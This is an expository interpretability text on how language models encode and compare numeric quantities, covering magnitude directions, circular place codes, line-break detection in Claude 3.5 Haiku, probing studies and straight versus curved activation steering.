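The writing direction is the direction in which the activation moves when the quantity changes. The reading direction is the weight vector that best recovers the quantity, which also has to cancel everything else that overlaps with the quantity.

Suppose a model writes one quantity along a₁ = (1, 0) and another along a₂ = (0.8, 0.6). If the first is 3 and the second is 5, the activation is 3a₁ + 5a₂ = (7, 3). Reading along a₁ gives 7, which mixes the two quantities. Reading with the weight vector b₁ = (1, −1.33) gives 7 − 4 = 3, the value of the first quantity. The second quantity has no effect on this reading because b₁ is perpendicular to a₂, but b₁ points 53 degrees away from a₁.

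Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that the two directions can be almost at right angles even when a model stores many features. Start with nearly orthogonal vectors of length 1, one vector cᵢ for each feature and two extra vectors, a* and b*. Feature i has the writing vector aᵢ and the reading vector bᵢ:

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa*, bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*.

The dot product of bᵢ with feature i's writing vector, aᵢ, is close to 1, and its dot product with any other feature's writing vector is close to 0, so each reading is accurate as long as only a few features are active at once. The cosine similarity of aᵢ and bᵢ is about 1/(1 + λ²). With λ = 3 it is 0.1, so the two vectors are 84 degrees apart. At the same λ, the writing vectors of different features have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and are only 26 degrees apart.

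The construction requires long vectors. With λ = 3, each has length √10 ≈ 3.2, so reading with one multiplies independent noise in the activation by 3.2. Garg and colleagues show that if the vectors have length 1 and the readings are exact, the two directions must be the same. Their proof shows what is possible, not how far apart the directions are in actual models. It may clear up a common confusion about sparse autoencoders, which use the encoder's vector to read a feature and a different vector, the decoder's, to write it.

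Both directions can be estimated from data. Let c be the list of covariances between the quantity and each entry of the activation vector, and let C be the covariance matrix of the entries. Regressing the activation on the quantity gives a direction proportional to c, while regressing the quantity on the activation, without a penalty, gives one proportional to C⁻¹c. The two directions are parallel only if c is one of the principal component directions. One weakness of the first estimate is that c also includes the writing directions of any quantities correlated with the one of interest. The first partial least squares direction for birth year is an estimate of this kind.

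### Why a readable value may be unused

A neuron with input weights u responds to a quantity written along direction a in proportion to u·a. If u·a is close to zero for every later neuron and attention head, the model doesn't use the quantity. A probe can still read it perfectly, because the probe's weights are learned separately and don't have to match any weights in the model.

A value may also become readable too late, when few layers remain to use it. Yuchi and colleagues found that probes for numbers in scientific notation worked best near the top of the model. They suggest this is one reason the models compare such numbers poorly.

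Sun and colleagues tested whether a probe can read the correct answer when the model gives a different one. Their probes recovered the first digit of the true sum with more than 90 per cent accuracy, although the model's own first digit was wrong in about half of the problems. Even if all the probes' errors fell on the problems the model got wrong, the probes were right on at least 80 per cent of those problems.

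The probes could have learned to add the numbers themselves, so Sun and colleagues also trained probes on the digits of the two numbers being added. These probes recovered the digits at layer 5 with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. Probes could not read the sum until much later layers, which suggests that they relied on computation the model had already done. Sun and colleagues think that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the sum, and that the probes refine it where the model fails to.

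Štefánik and colleagues found that, in Llama 3.2 3B, a probe on at least one layer gave the correct result for 26.3 per cent of the multiplications the model got wrong and 94.4 per cent of the divisions it got wrong. These rates probably overestimate what the model knows, because each layer tested gave another chance of a match. For 26.1 per cent of the multiplications the model got right, the probes did not find the result at any layer.

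## How a model compares two quantities

A model may compare two quantities to find which is larger or to detect that they are equal or nearly equal. For example, it can compare birth years to say which of two people is older, or compare the character count with the line width to notice that a line of text is almost full. A magnitude direction makes it easy to find the order but hard to detect a match.

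### Deciding which is larger

Suppose that one activation vector holds both quantities, i along the direction a and j along the direction b:

h = h₀ + i·a + j·b.

If a and b are not parallel, there are weights w with w·a = 1 and w·b = −1. Then w·h is i − j plus a constant, and a neuron with these weights and the right threshold is active only when i is larger than j.

The two directions have to differ. If both quantities lay along a, the vector would contain only their sum, and 3 and 5 would look the same as 4 and 4. The quantities usually start at different tokens, so an attention head first has to copy one to the other's token. The head applies a learned matrix to what it copies, so it can write the copy along a new direction.

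Values need not be evenly spaced along a magnitude direction, because f(i) − f(j) has the same sign as i − j for any increasing function f. A place code can also give the order if some linear readout of the curve is monotone. With five values on a half circle, the first coordinate decreases throughout, so comparing first coordinates always gives the right order. But the difference in first coordinate is uneven, at 0.29 between 1 and 2 and 0.71 between 2 and 3. No linear readout is monotone around a full circle.

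### Detecting a match

If an attention head's query holds i and its key holds j, each along one direction, the attention score is proportional to i·j. For i = 42, the product is 1,764 at j = 42, 1,806 at j = 43 and 6,300 at j = 150. The head therefore attends most to the largest j, whatever i is.

The constant parts of the activations add further terms, so the general score is

A·ij + B·i + C·j + D.

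For a given i, this is still a straight line in j, so it cannot peak at j = i, but with A = 0, B = 1 and C = −1 it equals i − j. Gurnee and colleagues' argument that comparing two one-dimensional codes would only multiply the values and provide no natural threshold therefore holds only without the constant parts. A head with the score i − j would attend more to the previous line break as the line filled up. This could serve as a rough warning, but the head could not respond most strongly at one particular distance from the end.

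A second entry in the key solves the problem. With the query (i, 1) and the key (j, −j²/2), the score is

ij − j²/2 = i²/2 − (i − j)²/2.

The term i²/2 is the same for every key, so the score is highest at j = i and falls with the square of the difference. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, uses twice this score to look up the token at a given position. It credits the method to Barceló and colleagues.

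The query can stay on a straight line, but the key now lies on a parabola. A head computes its keys by applying a single matrix to the normalised residual stream. A matrix cannot turn a straight line into a curve, so the curve must already be present in the normalised residual stream.

The table shows the scores for i = 3 under each code. In the last row, the head turns the query by 45 degrees before comparing.

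| Value in the key | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude direction, ij | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| With the extra entry, ij − j²/2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Half circle | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Half circle, query turned by one step | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

The parabola works poorly over a long range. At i = 150, the best score is 11,250, but the score for 149 is only 0.5 lower. Attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, so a difference of 0.5 gives a neighbour 61 per cent as much weight as the match. With one token for each value and i well inside the range, the match receives only 40 per cent of the attention. Multiplying every score by 10 raises the match's share to 99 per cent, but it also raises the best score at i = 150 to 112,500.

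A place code does this with vectors of length 1. On the earlier curve with three sine-cosine pairs and 150 values, a match scores 1 and a neighbour scores 0.0041 less. Normalisation gives a magnitude direction a weak version of the same ability, because it bends the line into an arc. Even for the best-placed line of 150 values, a neighbour scores only 0.00002 to 0.00009 less than the match. To separate neighbours as well as the place code does, the head would have to multiply its scores by a factor 45 to 180 times as large.

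### How Claude 3.5 Haiku detects the end of a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses rotation to detect that a line is nearly full. It stores the width of each line at the line break that ends it, on a curve similar to the one for the character count. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for line width, as they had for the count, and compared the two sets' weight vectors.

In the residual stream, the probe for a given count was most similar to the probe for the same width, but their cosine similarity was at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues then passed the count probes through the query matrix of one attention head and the width probes through its key matrix. The highest cosine similarity rose to nearly 1, and each count probe was now most similar to the probe for a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

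This boundary head therefore attends to the previous line break when the count is a little below the line width. The same rotation works for every width, so the model doesn't need separate rules for 50-character and 80-character lines. It also works when double line breaks or vertical bars separate the lines. The ringing in both curves produces some false similarity at larger distances, but the exponential weighting of attention suppresses it.

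One such head can't measure the distance to the end by itself, because its response rises to a peak and falls again, so it gives most values at two different distances. Gurnee and colleagues found that one boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Suppose a head responds most strongly at 11 characters remaining and loses a twelfth of its peak response for every character away from 11. It responds at half strength to both 5 and 17. A similar head that peaks at 5 responds fully to 5 and not at all to 17, so the two heads together can distinguish 5 from 17.

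The model has boundary heads at several layers, usually in sets of about three with different offsets. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues examined most closely, the output of each head changes most over a different range of characters remaining:

| Head | Ranges in which its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output lies almost along a line, and the outputs sum to a curve in two dimensions on which the values are evenly spaced. Gurnee and colleagues repeated their substitution and removal experiments on this curve and got the same results as for the character count. The model therefore uses the distance that the heads compute, and the rotation is not just a pattern in the probes.

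### Whether the next word fits

The last step is to determine whether the next word is longer than the space remaining, in which case the model should break the line. Gurnee and colleagues took activations from about 90 per cent of the way through the model and averaged them separately for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, both from 1 to 15. The two sets of means lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and are only moderately curved.

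Adding a vector for the space remaining to one for the token length gives a point for each combination, much like i·a + j·b above. A single plane separates the points where the token fits from those where it does not. On real text, position relative to this plane predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it correctly ranks a random token that precedes a line break against one that does not 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors occur because the analysis used the word that actually followed, while the model had only a prediction of it.

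Individual features show the same decision. In the aluminum example, a feature for the approaching end of the line and a feature for predicting "aluminum" both activate a third feature, which raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features are active only when the next token barely fits, and they make a break less likely. These features must be inactive both when the token is too long and when there is plenty of room, which requires two thresholds on the same difference, so a single plane cannot produce their response.

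Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the low curvature may suffice here because a small range leaves room for wide spacing. This is plausible, but the task differs as well as the range. The boundary heads detect a near match, which requires a curve, while the last step only has to determine which value is larger. Separating the two explanations would require a model that has to order values over a long range.

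### Comparing written numbers along straight lines

Written numbers are a partial test, because models represent them with both a magnitude direction and circles. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Its activations for numbers are visibly curved, but the model appears to compare the numbers mostly along straight lines.

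The model first places each number along its own direction. A head in layer 14 then attends to the first number, whatever its value, and copies it to the second number's token. There the two numbers lie along directions v₁ and v₂, whose cosine similarity is −0.08:

x = v₁·f₁(y₁) + v₂·f₂(y₂).

This arrangement makes ordering easy because a straight line in the plane of v₁ and v₂ separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is larger.

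To test whether the model uses these directions, Hindupur and colleagues ran pairs of prompts that differed in one number. For example, one prompt compares 99 with 61, and the other compares 12 with 61. The model correctly answers 61 to the second prompt. They then copied one component of the activation from the run with 99 into the run with 12. If the component carries the magnitude that the model compares, the model should now treat the first number as larger and answer 12. The table shows how often the answer switched this way, judged by its first digit.

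| Inserted component | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| One direction at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0% | not tested |
| v₁ at the second number, layer 14 | 71.0% | not tested |
| v₂ at the second number, layer 13 | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole residual stream at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

The plane has two dimensions out of 3,584 and works almost as well as the whole vector. The model answered 12 instead of copying the inserted 99 because it had computed which position held the larger number and then looked up the number at that position.

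The model compares the numbers in two steps, although a single neuron could determine their order with one threshold in this plane. Some neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers only within a limited range, and others detect that range or respond when the two numbers are close. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results into a comparison that works across the full range of numbers. Freezing 12 neurons in the two layers made inserting the plane much less effective.

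The local comparisons may compensate for uneven spacing. Positions along these directions roughly follow the logarithm of the number, and on a logarithmic scale the step from 10 to 11 is about nine times as large as the step from 98 to 99. The functions f₁ and f₂ may also differ, so a single threshold could order close pairs wrongly in part of the range. Hindupur and colleagues did not test this explanation.

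The insertion experiments also left out close pairs, testing only numbers that differed by at least 10. Qwen correctly orders all 8,010 pairs of different two-digit numbers, including 41 and 42, but a direction that distinguishes only about nine levels between 10 and 99 could pass the insertion test. The result shows that straight lines are enough for coarse comparisons of 90 values, but the circles could still help with close ones. It also doesn't settle whether a small range favours a simpler code, since the test needed only a few distinct levels.

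Hindupur and colleagues point out that their experiments show these directions are sufficient to change the answer but don't establish that they are necessary. They found some of the directions by training them to change the answer, which can pick up shortcuts. Identifying a specific attention head and neurons makes a shortcut less likely. The study covers only one model and one kind of comparison.

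With three numbers, the model seems to mark each number that is the largest so far. For 30, 80 and 50, the marks would be yes, yes and no. The last "yes" belongs to 80, the maximum. Hindupur and colleagues suspect that the model reads the marks from last to first, but they did not work out how. The evidence is weaker than for two numbers, because for some orderings the insertions changed the model's scores but almost never its answer.

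### Comparing recalled years and lengths with units

When the prompt contains only names, the model has to recall the quantities before it can compare them. El-Shangiti and colleagues asked three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They also asked Llama 3 8B about years of death and latitudes. A partial least squares regression with five components predicted each property from the activations with an R² above 0.8.

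They then moved the activation at the second name along the first component and counted how often the yes-or-no answer changed. For years of birth and death, this changed the answer far more often than moving it in a random direction did. The effect appeared only in about the first half of the layers, perhaps because the model had already made the comparison by the later layers. For latitude, the difference from a random direction was small, but the model was right on only 56 per cent of those questions even with the best prompt.

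The measure counts every changed answer, including those that change the wrong way. If the direction carries the birth year, moving Messi's birth to a later year should only change answers from "no" to "yes". Reporting "no"-to-"yes" and "yes"-to-"no" changes separately would make the test much stricter. The result is evidence that a linear subspace affects the comparison, but it doesn't show that the model subtracts one year from the other.

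Lengths and weights add the problem of units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. On a logarithmic scale, the right answer depends on the sign of

(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂),

where r is the number and s is the size of the unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using logarithms to base 10, the difference between the numbers is +1.96 and the difference between the units is −2. The sum is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

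The models made most of their errors when the difference in number and the difference in unit nearly cancelled. Sasaki and colleagues used several sets of variables to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer. On pairs of metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference in size explained 2 per cent of the variance in this preference, while the signs of the number and unit differences explained 76 per cent. The model therefore seems to rely on which number is larger and which unit is larger, without combining the exact amounts.

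The figure of 2 per cent makes the contrast look larger than it is. Sasaki and colleagues fitted a straight line to pairs of all sizes. Such a line predicts almost no preference near a tie, so it would fit badly there even if the model always confidently chose the right answer. The drop in accuracy near ties is better evidence that the model doesn't convert the units exactly.

Inserting activations from other prompts gave a similar result. Replacing subspaces for the two differences changed the answers as predicted more often than replacing subspaces for the two lengths on a common scale. But each difference had a subspace of 512 dimensions, which is large enough to contain a curve, so the experiment shows which variables the model combines but not whether it stores them along magnitude directions.

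### Rankings that a model holds but does not state

Mixed notation causes a similar problem. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models which number was larger in pairs such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². The models never made a mistake when both numbers were in the same notation. With mixed notation and one worked example in the prompt, they were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time.

A linear classifier trained on activations at the end of the question was right 93.5 to 98.9 per cent of the time. The table compares its accuracy with that of the models' stated answers before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on the task. The last column shows results from fine-tuning that also rewarded the model for making the ranking easier for a classifier to read.

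| Model | Stated | Classifier | Stated after fine-tuning | With the extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
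| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The classifier's accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has compared the numbers. If the last token holds both magnitudes along separate directions, a linear classifier can subtract one from the other itself. Yuchi and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of numbers that differed by less than about 15 per cent. On these pairs, estimating each magnitude with a separate regression and comparing the estimates was no better than guessing, but the classifiers did much better in four of the seven models. Those four models have probably compared the numbers internally, although the last token might instead hold the magnitudes more precisely than the regressions could read them from the number tokens.

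The gap between stated and internal answers also has a simpler cause in some models. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, which suggests they copied the form of the example and ignored the values. The comparison is also uneven, because the classifiers learned from many labelled pairs while the models saw one example. More examples in the prompt improved the stated answers, and fine-tuning raised their average accuracy from 57 to 92 per cent.

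The extra reward raised the average further, to 95 per cent, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly worse with it. Yuchi and colleagues take the gain as evidence that a better internal comparison leads to better answers. But they applied the reward about 90 per cent of the way through the layers, and training can change all the earlier layers to increase it. The gain therefore doesn't show which representation improved. They also did not edit the ranking directly to see whether the stated answer changed too.

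## Changing the value by steering

Steering changes an activation vector while the model is running, and the remaining layers use the changed vector. If the edit matches how the model encodes a quantity, the model should behave as though that quantity had a different value. For example, raising the encoded character count should make it break a line early. An edit that doesn't match the encoding can still give the right answer at its end point, so its errors are easy to miss.

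### Three procedures

In these formulas, x is the value the model currently represents, y is the value we want, and h′ is the edited activation vector. The simplest procedure adds a multiple of a fixed direction:

h′ = h + α·v.

With a magnitude direction, the activation is h₀ + f(x)·v, so adding α·v with α = f(y) − f(x) changes the represented value from x to y. If f is logarithmic, moving from 10 to 20 takes the same α as moving from 50 to 100.

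A researcher can also swap one value mean for another:

h′ = h + P(μ_y − μ_x).

Here μ_x and μ_y are the mean activations for the values x and y, and P projects their difference onto the subspace the code occupies. The edit leaves the rest of the token's activation unchanged, including its deviation from the mean for x. If x is unknown, one can overwrite the subspace with h′ = h − P·h + P·μ_y, but this also erases the deviation.

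Steering along the curve needs a curve fitted through the value means:

h′(t) = h − P·h + s(u_x + t·(u_y − u_x)).

The function s gives the point on the curve at a coordinate u, so as t runs from 0 to 1 the activation passes through all the values between x and y.

Adding a fixed direction suits a magnitude direction. Swapping the current value's mean activation for the target value's suits both codes. On a magnitude direction, this swap is the same edit as adding a multiple of v, and on a place code, it moves the activation to the target's location. Steering along the curve suits a place code when there is no mean activation for the target value, or when the value should change gradually.

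A swap adds a single vector, so it also moves the activation in a straight line. On a place code, this is harmless if the move starts at the mean for the current value and ends at the mean for the target, but stopping partway, overshooting, or reusing the vector from a different starting value causes errors.

### Why a straight path fails on a circle

If two points on a circle are separated by an angle θ at the centre, the midpoint of the straight line between them lies cos(θ/2) times the radius from the centre.

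| Angle between the points | Length halfway |
|---|---|
| 45° | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0.71 |
| 135° | 0.38 |
| 180° | 0 |

A shorter vector signals the value more weakly, and halfway between two opposite points it contains no information about the value at all.

The angle also changes unevenly along the line. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle and we steer from Monday to Thursday. Tuesday and Wednesday are each the nearest day for a third of the path along the circle, but for only 14 per cent of the straight line. While either is nearest, the vector's length is between 0.22 and 0.36 of the radius. The model therefore receives a strong Monday signal, then brief, weak signals for Tuesday and Wednesday, then a strong Thursday signal.

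Reusing a vector causes different errors. On the half circle with five values, the step from 1 to 2 is (−0.29, 0.71). Adding it to the vector for 3 gives (−0.29, 1.71), which points at about 3.2 and is 1.73 times the correct length. Adding it to the vector for 5 moves the value back to about 4.4. However many times we add the step to the vector for 1, the result never points beyond 3.5.

Ringing makes long moves worse. On the earlier curve with three sine-cosine pairs and 150 values, values 30 apart have a cosine similarity of −0.44. If we move in a straight line from 20 to 80, the dot product with the vector for 50 is −0.44 at both ends and therefore everywhere in between. A neuron tuned to 50 would not activate anywhere along the line, although the value is supposed to pass through 50. The midpoint has a dot product of 0.47 with the vectors for both 20 and 80.

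### Swapping the character count

The edit that Gurnee and colleagues made at the end of the aluminum example is a swap of this kind:

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where a is the original activation and c replaces the true count of 42. As described earlier, the six-dimensional part of this edit was enough to change whether Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted a newline.

"Aluminum" takes up ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so it fits within a line width of 50 if the count is at most 40. Lowering the count from 42 to 40 should therefore be about enough to make the model write the word instead of breaking the line.

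The edit has to be consistent across tokens and layers. Gurnee and colleagues also adjusted the count at the previous token to agree with the edit, and in each of the three layers they started from the original activation. Adding μ_c − μ₄₂ to the running activation at three layers in a row would instead shift it by up to three times the intended amount.

For the number of characters remaining, a swap in two dimensions at a single token was enough.

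These swaps cover a single prompt. They also don't show that a straight path would fail, because each substituted mean lies on the curve. To test that, one could add increasing fractions of a single difference, such as μ₂₀ − μ₄₂, and check whether the newline prediction changes at the same effective count.

### Steering along the curve in Llama 3.1 8B

Wurgaft and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition problems whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They edited the residual stream at the last token in layer 28, near the end of the model, where the answer should already be present.

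To fit the curve, they reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged them over all prompts with the same correct answer. They then fitted a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly, so that it passed exactly through every average. For weekdays and months, they closed the spline into a loop.

They fitted another curve to the model's normal outputs. Each output was a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens together. To measure how unnatural a steered path was, they took 50 points along it and added up the distances between the model's output and the nearest normal output:

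E = Σ over the 50 points of −log(Σᵢ √(pᵢ·qᵢ)).

Here p is the steered output and q is the nearest point on the curve of normal outputs. The inner sum measures how much the two overlap. If they are identical, the sum is 1 and the distance is zero.

The table shows the average E for each task. The last two columns convert it to a typical overlap at a single point, e^(−E/50).

| Answers | E along the curve | E on the straight line | Overlap, curve | Overlap, straight line |
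|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

In every task, steering along the straight line produces outputs 2.6 to 3.0 times as unnatural as steering along the curve. The absolute difference is tiny for weekdays and months but substantial for ages. Steering ages along the curve produces less natural outputs than steering weekdays along the straight line.

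### Jumps between distant values

Along the curve, probability moved steadily from one value to its neighbour, but on the straight line it often jumped between non-adjacent values, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. E does not always capture this difference in the order of the answers. Near the middle of some paths, unrelated tokens together had more probability than any single answer.

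The circle explains both effects. Most of the change in angle happens in a short stretch near the middle, so the model is unlikely to output the intermediate values. The vector is also shortest there, so it carries little information about any value, and the model may produce something unrelated.

E doesn't penalise the jumps themselves. If the output stayed on Monday for half the path and then switched cleanly to Thursday, every output would be normal and E would be close to zero. This may be why the straight line scores so well for weekdays. A more direct test would be to count how many intermediate values become the most likely answer and check whether they do so in order.

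### How strong the straight-line baseline is

Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the entire activation vector when steering along the straight line, but only the 64 principal components when steering along the curve. The straight-line method could therefore have done worse because it erased other information about the prompt, rather than because of the shape of its path.

This probably doesn't explain the results. There were only 49 weekday prompts and 48 letter prompts, and 49 vectors vary in at most 48 dimensions. The principal components therefore captured all the variation among those prompts, and replacing them was the same as replacing the entire vector. If the steering prompts came from the same sets, the two methods erased the same information in these tasks. The straight line was still 2.7 times as unnatural for weekdays and 2.9 times for letters, about the same as for months and ages.

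The curve also has the advantage of using more data. To steer from age 36 to age 91, the straight line uses two value means, while the curve uses those two and the 54 in between. The comparison is still a fair test of the representation's shape, since a magnitude direction would have put the intermediate means on the line anyway. But a stronger baseline could use the same two means, moving along the straight line and rescaling each point to the usual distance from the centre. On a circle, this restores the full distance everywhere except exactly halfway between opposite points. If this baseline removed most of the unnatural outputs, the main problem with the straight line would be the reduced distance from the centre, not the missing intermediate means.

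Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, starting from a path through normal outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The search began on the straight line and could change 32 dimensions, but it ended closer to the curve, which is further evidence for it. They measured closeness with an R² that is 1 when a path lies exactly on the curve.

| Answers | R² after the search | R² of the straight line |
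|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

For months, letters and ages, the search included a small penalty on vectors that differed in length from the two end points. Vectors along a straight line across a circle get shorter near the middle, so this penalty somewhat favours the curve. The search for weekdays had no such penalty and still reached 0.77, so its result is the most convincing of the four. The result for ages is weaker because less than half of the variation in the path lies along the curve.

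Wurgaft and colleagues also steered the position of a car in a small video model, which is not a transformer. Although a linear probe read the position with an R² of about 0.95, moving the activation in a straight line did not move the car smoothly. The model drew a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to the end position. When they moved the activation along the curve instead, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

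### Steering the uncertainty by accident

A value mean can also reflect the model's uncertainty about the value. Wurgaft and colleagues asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B to add between 1 and 20 days to a weekday. Larger additions made the model less certain, and the value means formed a separate circle for each range of additions. The circles were stacked roughly in a curved cylinder. Moving around one circle changed the day, and the answers were more spread out on the circles for larger additions.

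If we averaged over easy and hard questions together, a swap could change the model's confidence as well as the day. To change only the day, we should compute both means from equally hard questions.

The same problem arises when a model represents an entire distribution. Sarfati and colleagues steered the mean that Llama-3.2-1B infers from a list of numbers. They took the last-layer activations for lists with a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300. The predictions moved towards 500, but their variance was much larger than that of the numbers in the lists. When they instead moved the activations along a spline through the average activations for intermediate means, the predictions stayed close to a normal distribution with the original standard deviation of 100.

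The failure of the straight line is a little surprising here. The output layer gives every number a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 100, the score of the number n is −(n − μ)²/20,000, up to a constant. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives

−(n − 500)²/20,000 − 2,

which is again a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, now centred on 500. If the scores had exactly this form and depended linearly on the activation, the straight path would work perfectly.

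So one of these assumptions must be wrong. The model may give distant numbers more probability than a normal distribution would. For example, if no score were more than 4 below the peak, the averaged score would be −2 at 300, 500 and 700, and the prediction would be very broad. The normalisation before the output layer could also distort the average. The scores far from the mean are worth checking before attributing the whole effect to the curve.

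The model also makes broad predictions without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predictions quickly moved to the new mean, but their variance rose and took about 300 tokens to settle. Steering along the straight path may therefore lead to a state like the one the model enters when the evidence changes, but it still fails if the aim is a confident belief in 500.

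Sarfati and colleagues also steered with the weights of their probes. Adding the difference between the weights for 700 and 300 again distorted the predictions. Steering along the curve formed by the probe weights preserved the standard deviation, but only for means between about 300 and 500. This fits the distinction between directions used to read a value and directions used to write it.

### Curved steering without a known quantity

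Fitting a curve through the mean activation for each value requires activations grouped by value. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this requirement. Their method maps activations into new coordinates with kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation among polynomial combinations of the original entries. It then adds a straight step in the new coordinates and maps the result back, so the activation follows a curved path in the original space. The part of the activation that the new coordinates can't represent stays unchanged.

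The experiments covered eight traits in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. Four traits were tendencies measured by multiple-choice questions, and four were tones of writing, such as humour, scored by another language model. The results are more mixed than the summary's claim that the curved method consistently outperforms the linear one. The curved method did better in ten of the 16 comparisons, the linear method did better in five, and one was a tie. In the Llama model, the curved method raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the linear method. For rudeness in the same model, the linear method raised the score by 85.7 points out of 100, compared with 26.1 for the curved method.

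Part of the difference may come from how steering strength is measured. A step of size α in the new coordinates doesn't move the activation by α, so the same setting can produce edits of different sizes in the two methods. The same issue affects Raval and colleagues' artificial data, in which the activations lie on patches of a sphere. To increase the curvature from 2 to 20, they made the sphere ten times smaller, so a straight step of the same size went ten times as far relative to the data, and it's not surprising that the straight method then left the sphere.

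This study is only indirect evidence about scalar quantities, because it compares texts with and without a trait and so has no intermediate values to pass through in order. It does show that a curved method isn't automatically better when nobody knows which curve the model uses.

### When one direction is enough

A single direction should work if the model uses a magnitude direction, and it can also work on a place code under some conditions.

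Short moves are one such case. On the curve with three sine-cosine pairs, values five apart have a cosine similarity of 0.90, so the point halfway between them has a length of √((1 + 0.90)/2) = 0.97. The straight line and the curve nearly coincide over this distance. One can therefore cover a long range in many short steps if one recalculates the direction at each step.

The effect of steering also depends on how later layers read the value. On the half circle, a neuron that reads only the first coordinate responds identically to a point on the curve and to the point directly below it on a straight line. If the model only has to compare two values, an edit along a straight line may give exactly the right behaviour. This is consistent with the roughly ordered changes in recalled birth years, and with the single direction that Hindupur and colleagues used to change comparisons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

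Cacioli used ridge regression on log-magnitude to find a single direction for written numbers in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. As the models again compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Cacioli moved the activations along this direction at four strengths and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. Cacioli then repeated the edit with ten random directions.

| Model and layer | Effect relative to random directions |
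|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 4.07 times |
| Llama, layer 23 | 1.22 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 2.85 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 2.29 times |

In the earlier layers, stronger edits had steadily larger effects, while in the later layers the strength made no difference. Logarithmic spacing is clearest in the later layers, so a clear pattern in the activations doesn't show where the model uses the quantity. However, the contrast between earlier and later layers is much larger in Llama than in Mistral.

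The effect is also small. In Llama's layer 5, the average change in probability was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a random direction. This shows that the direction has a specific influence, but not that one direction is enough to set the value.

The direction is uncertain because many directions reach an R² of 1 with 26 numbers and 4,096 entries. Cacioli checked that the first principal component of the value means correlated with log-magnitude above 0.8, which makes the direction plausible but doesn't determine it.

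Steering may have a weak effect in later layers because the model has already compared the numbers by then, as seems to happen with birth years, or because it reads the magnitude there from several dimensions at once. Swapping value means across several dimensions in those layers would help distinguish these explanations. If the swap changed the answer where steering along the single direction did not, the later layers would still be using the magnitude. If neither changed the answer, the comparison was probably already complete.

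### Stating the strength of an edit

Published steering strengths are often raw multiples of a vector, so the same strength can produce different relative changes in different models. Wu and colleagues calculated vectors for concepts such as Paris by subtracting the average activation for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about the concept. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, adding the raw vector once moved the activation by 0.12 to 0.27 times the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size.

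They therefore recommend fixing the strength relative to the activation's length:

h′ = h + c·‖h‖·d/‖d‖,

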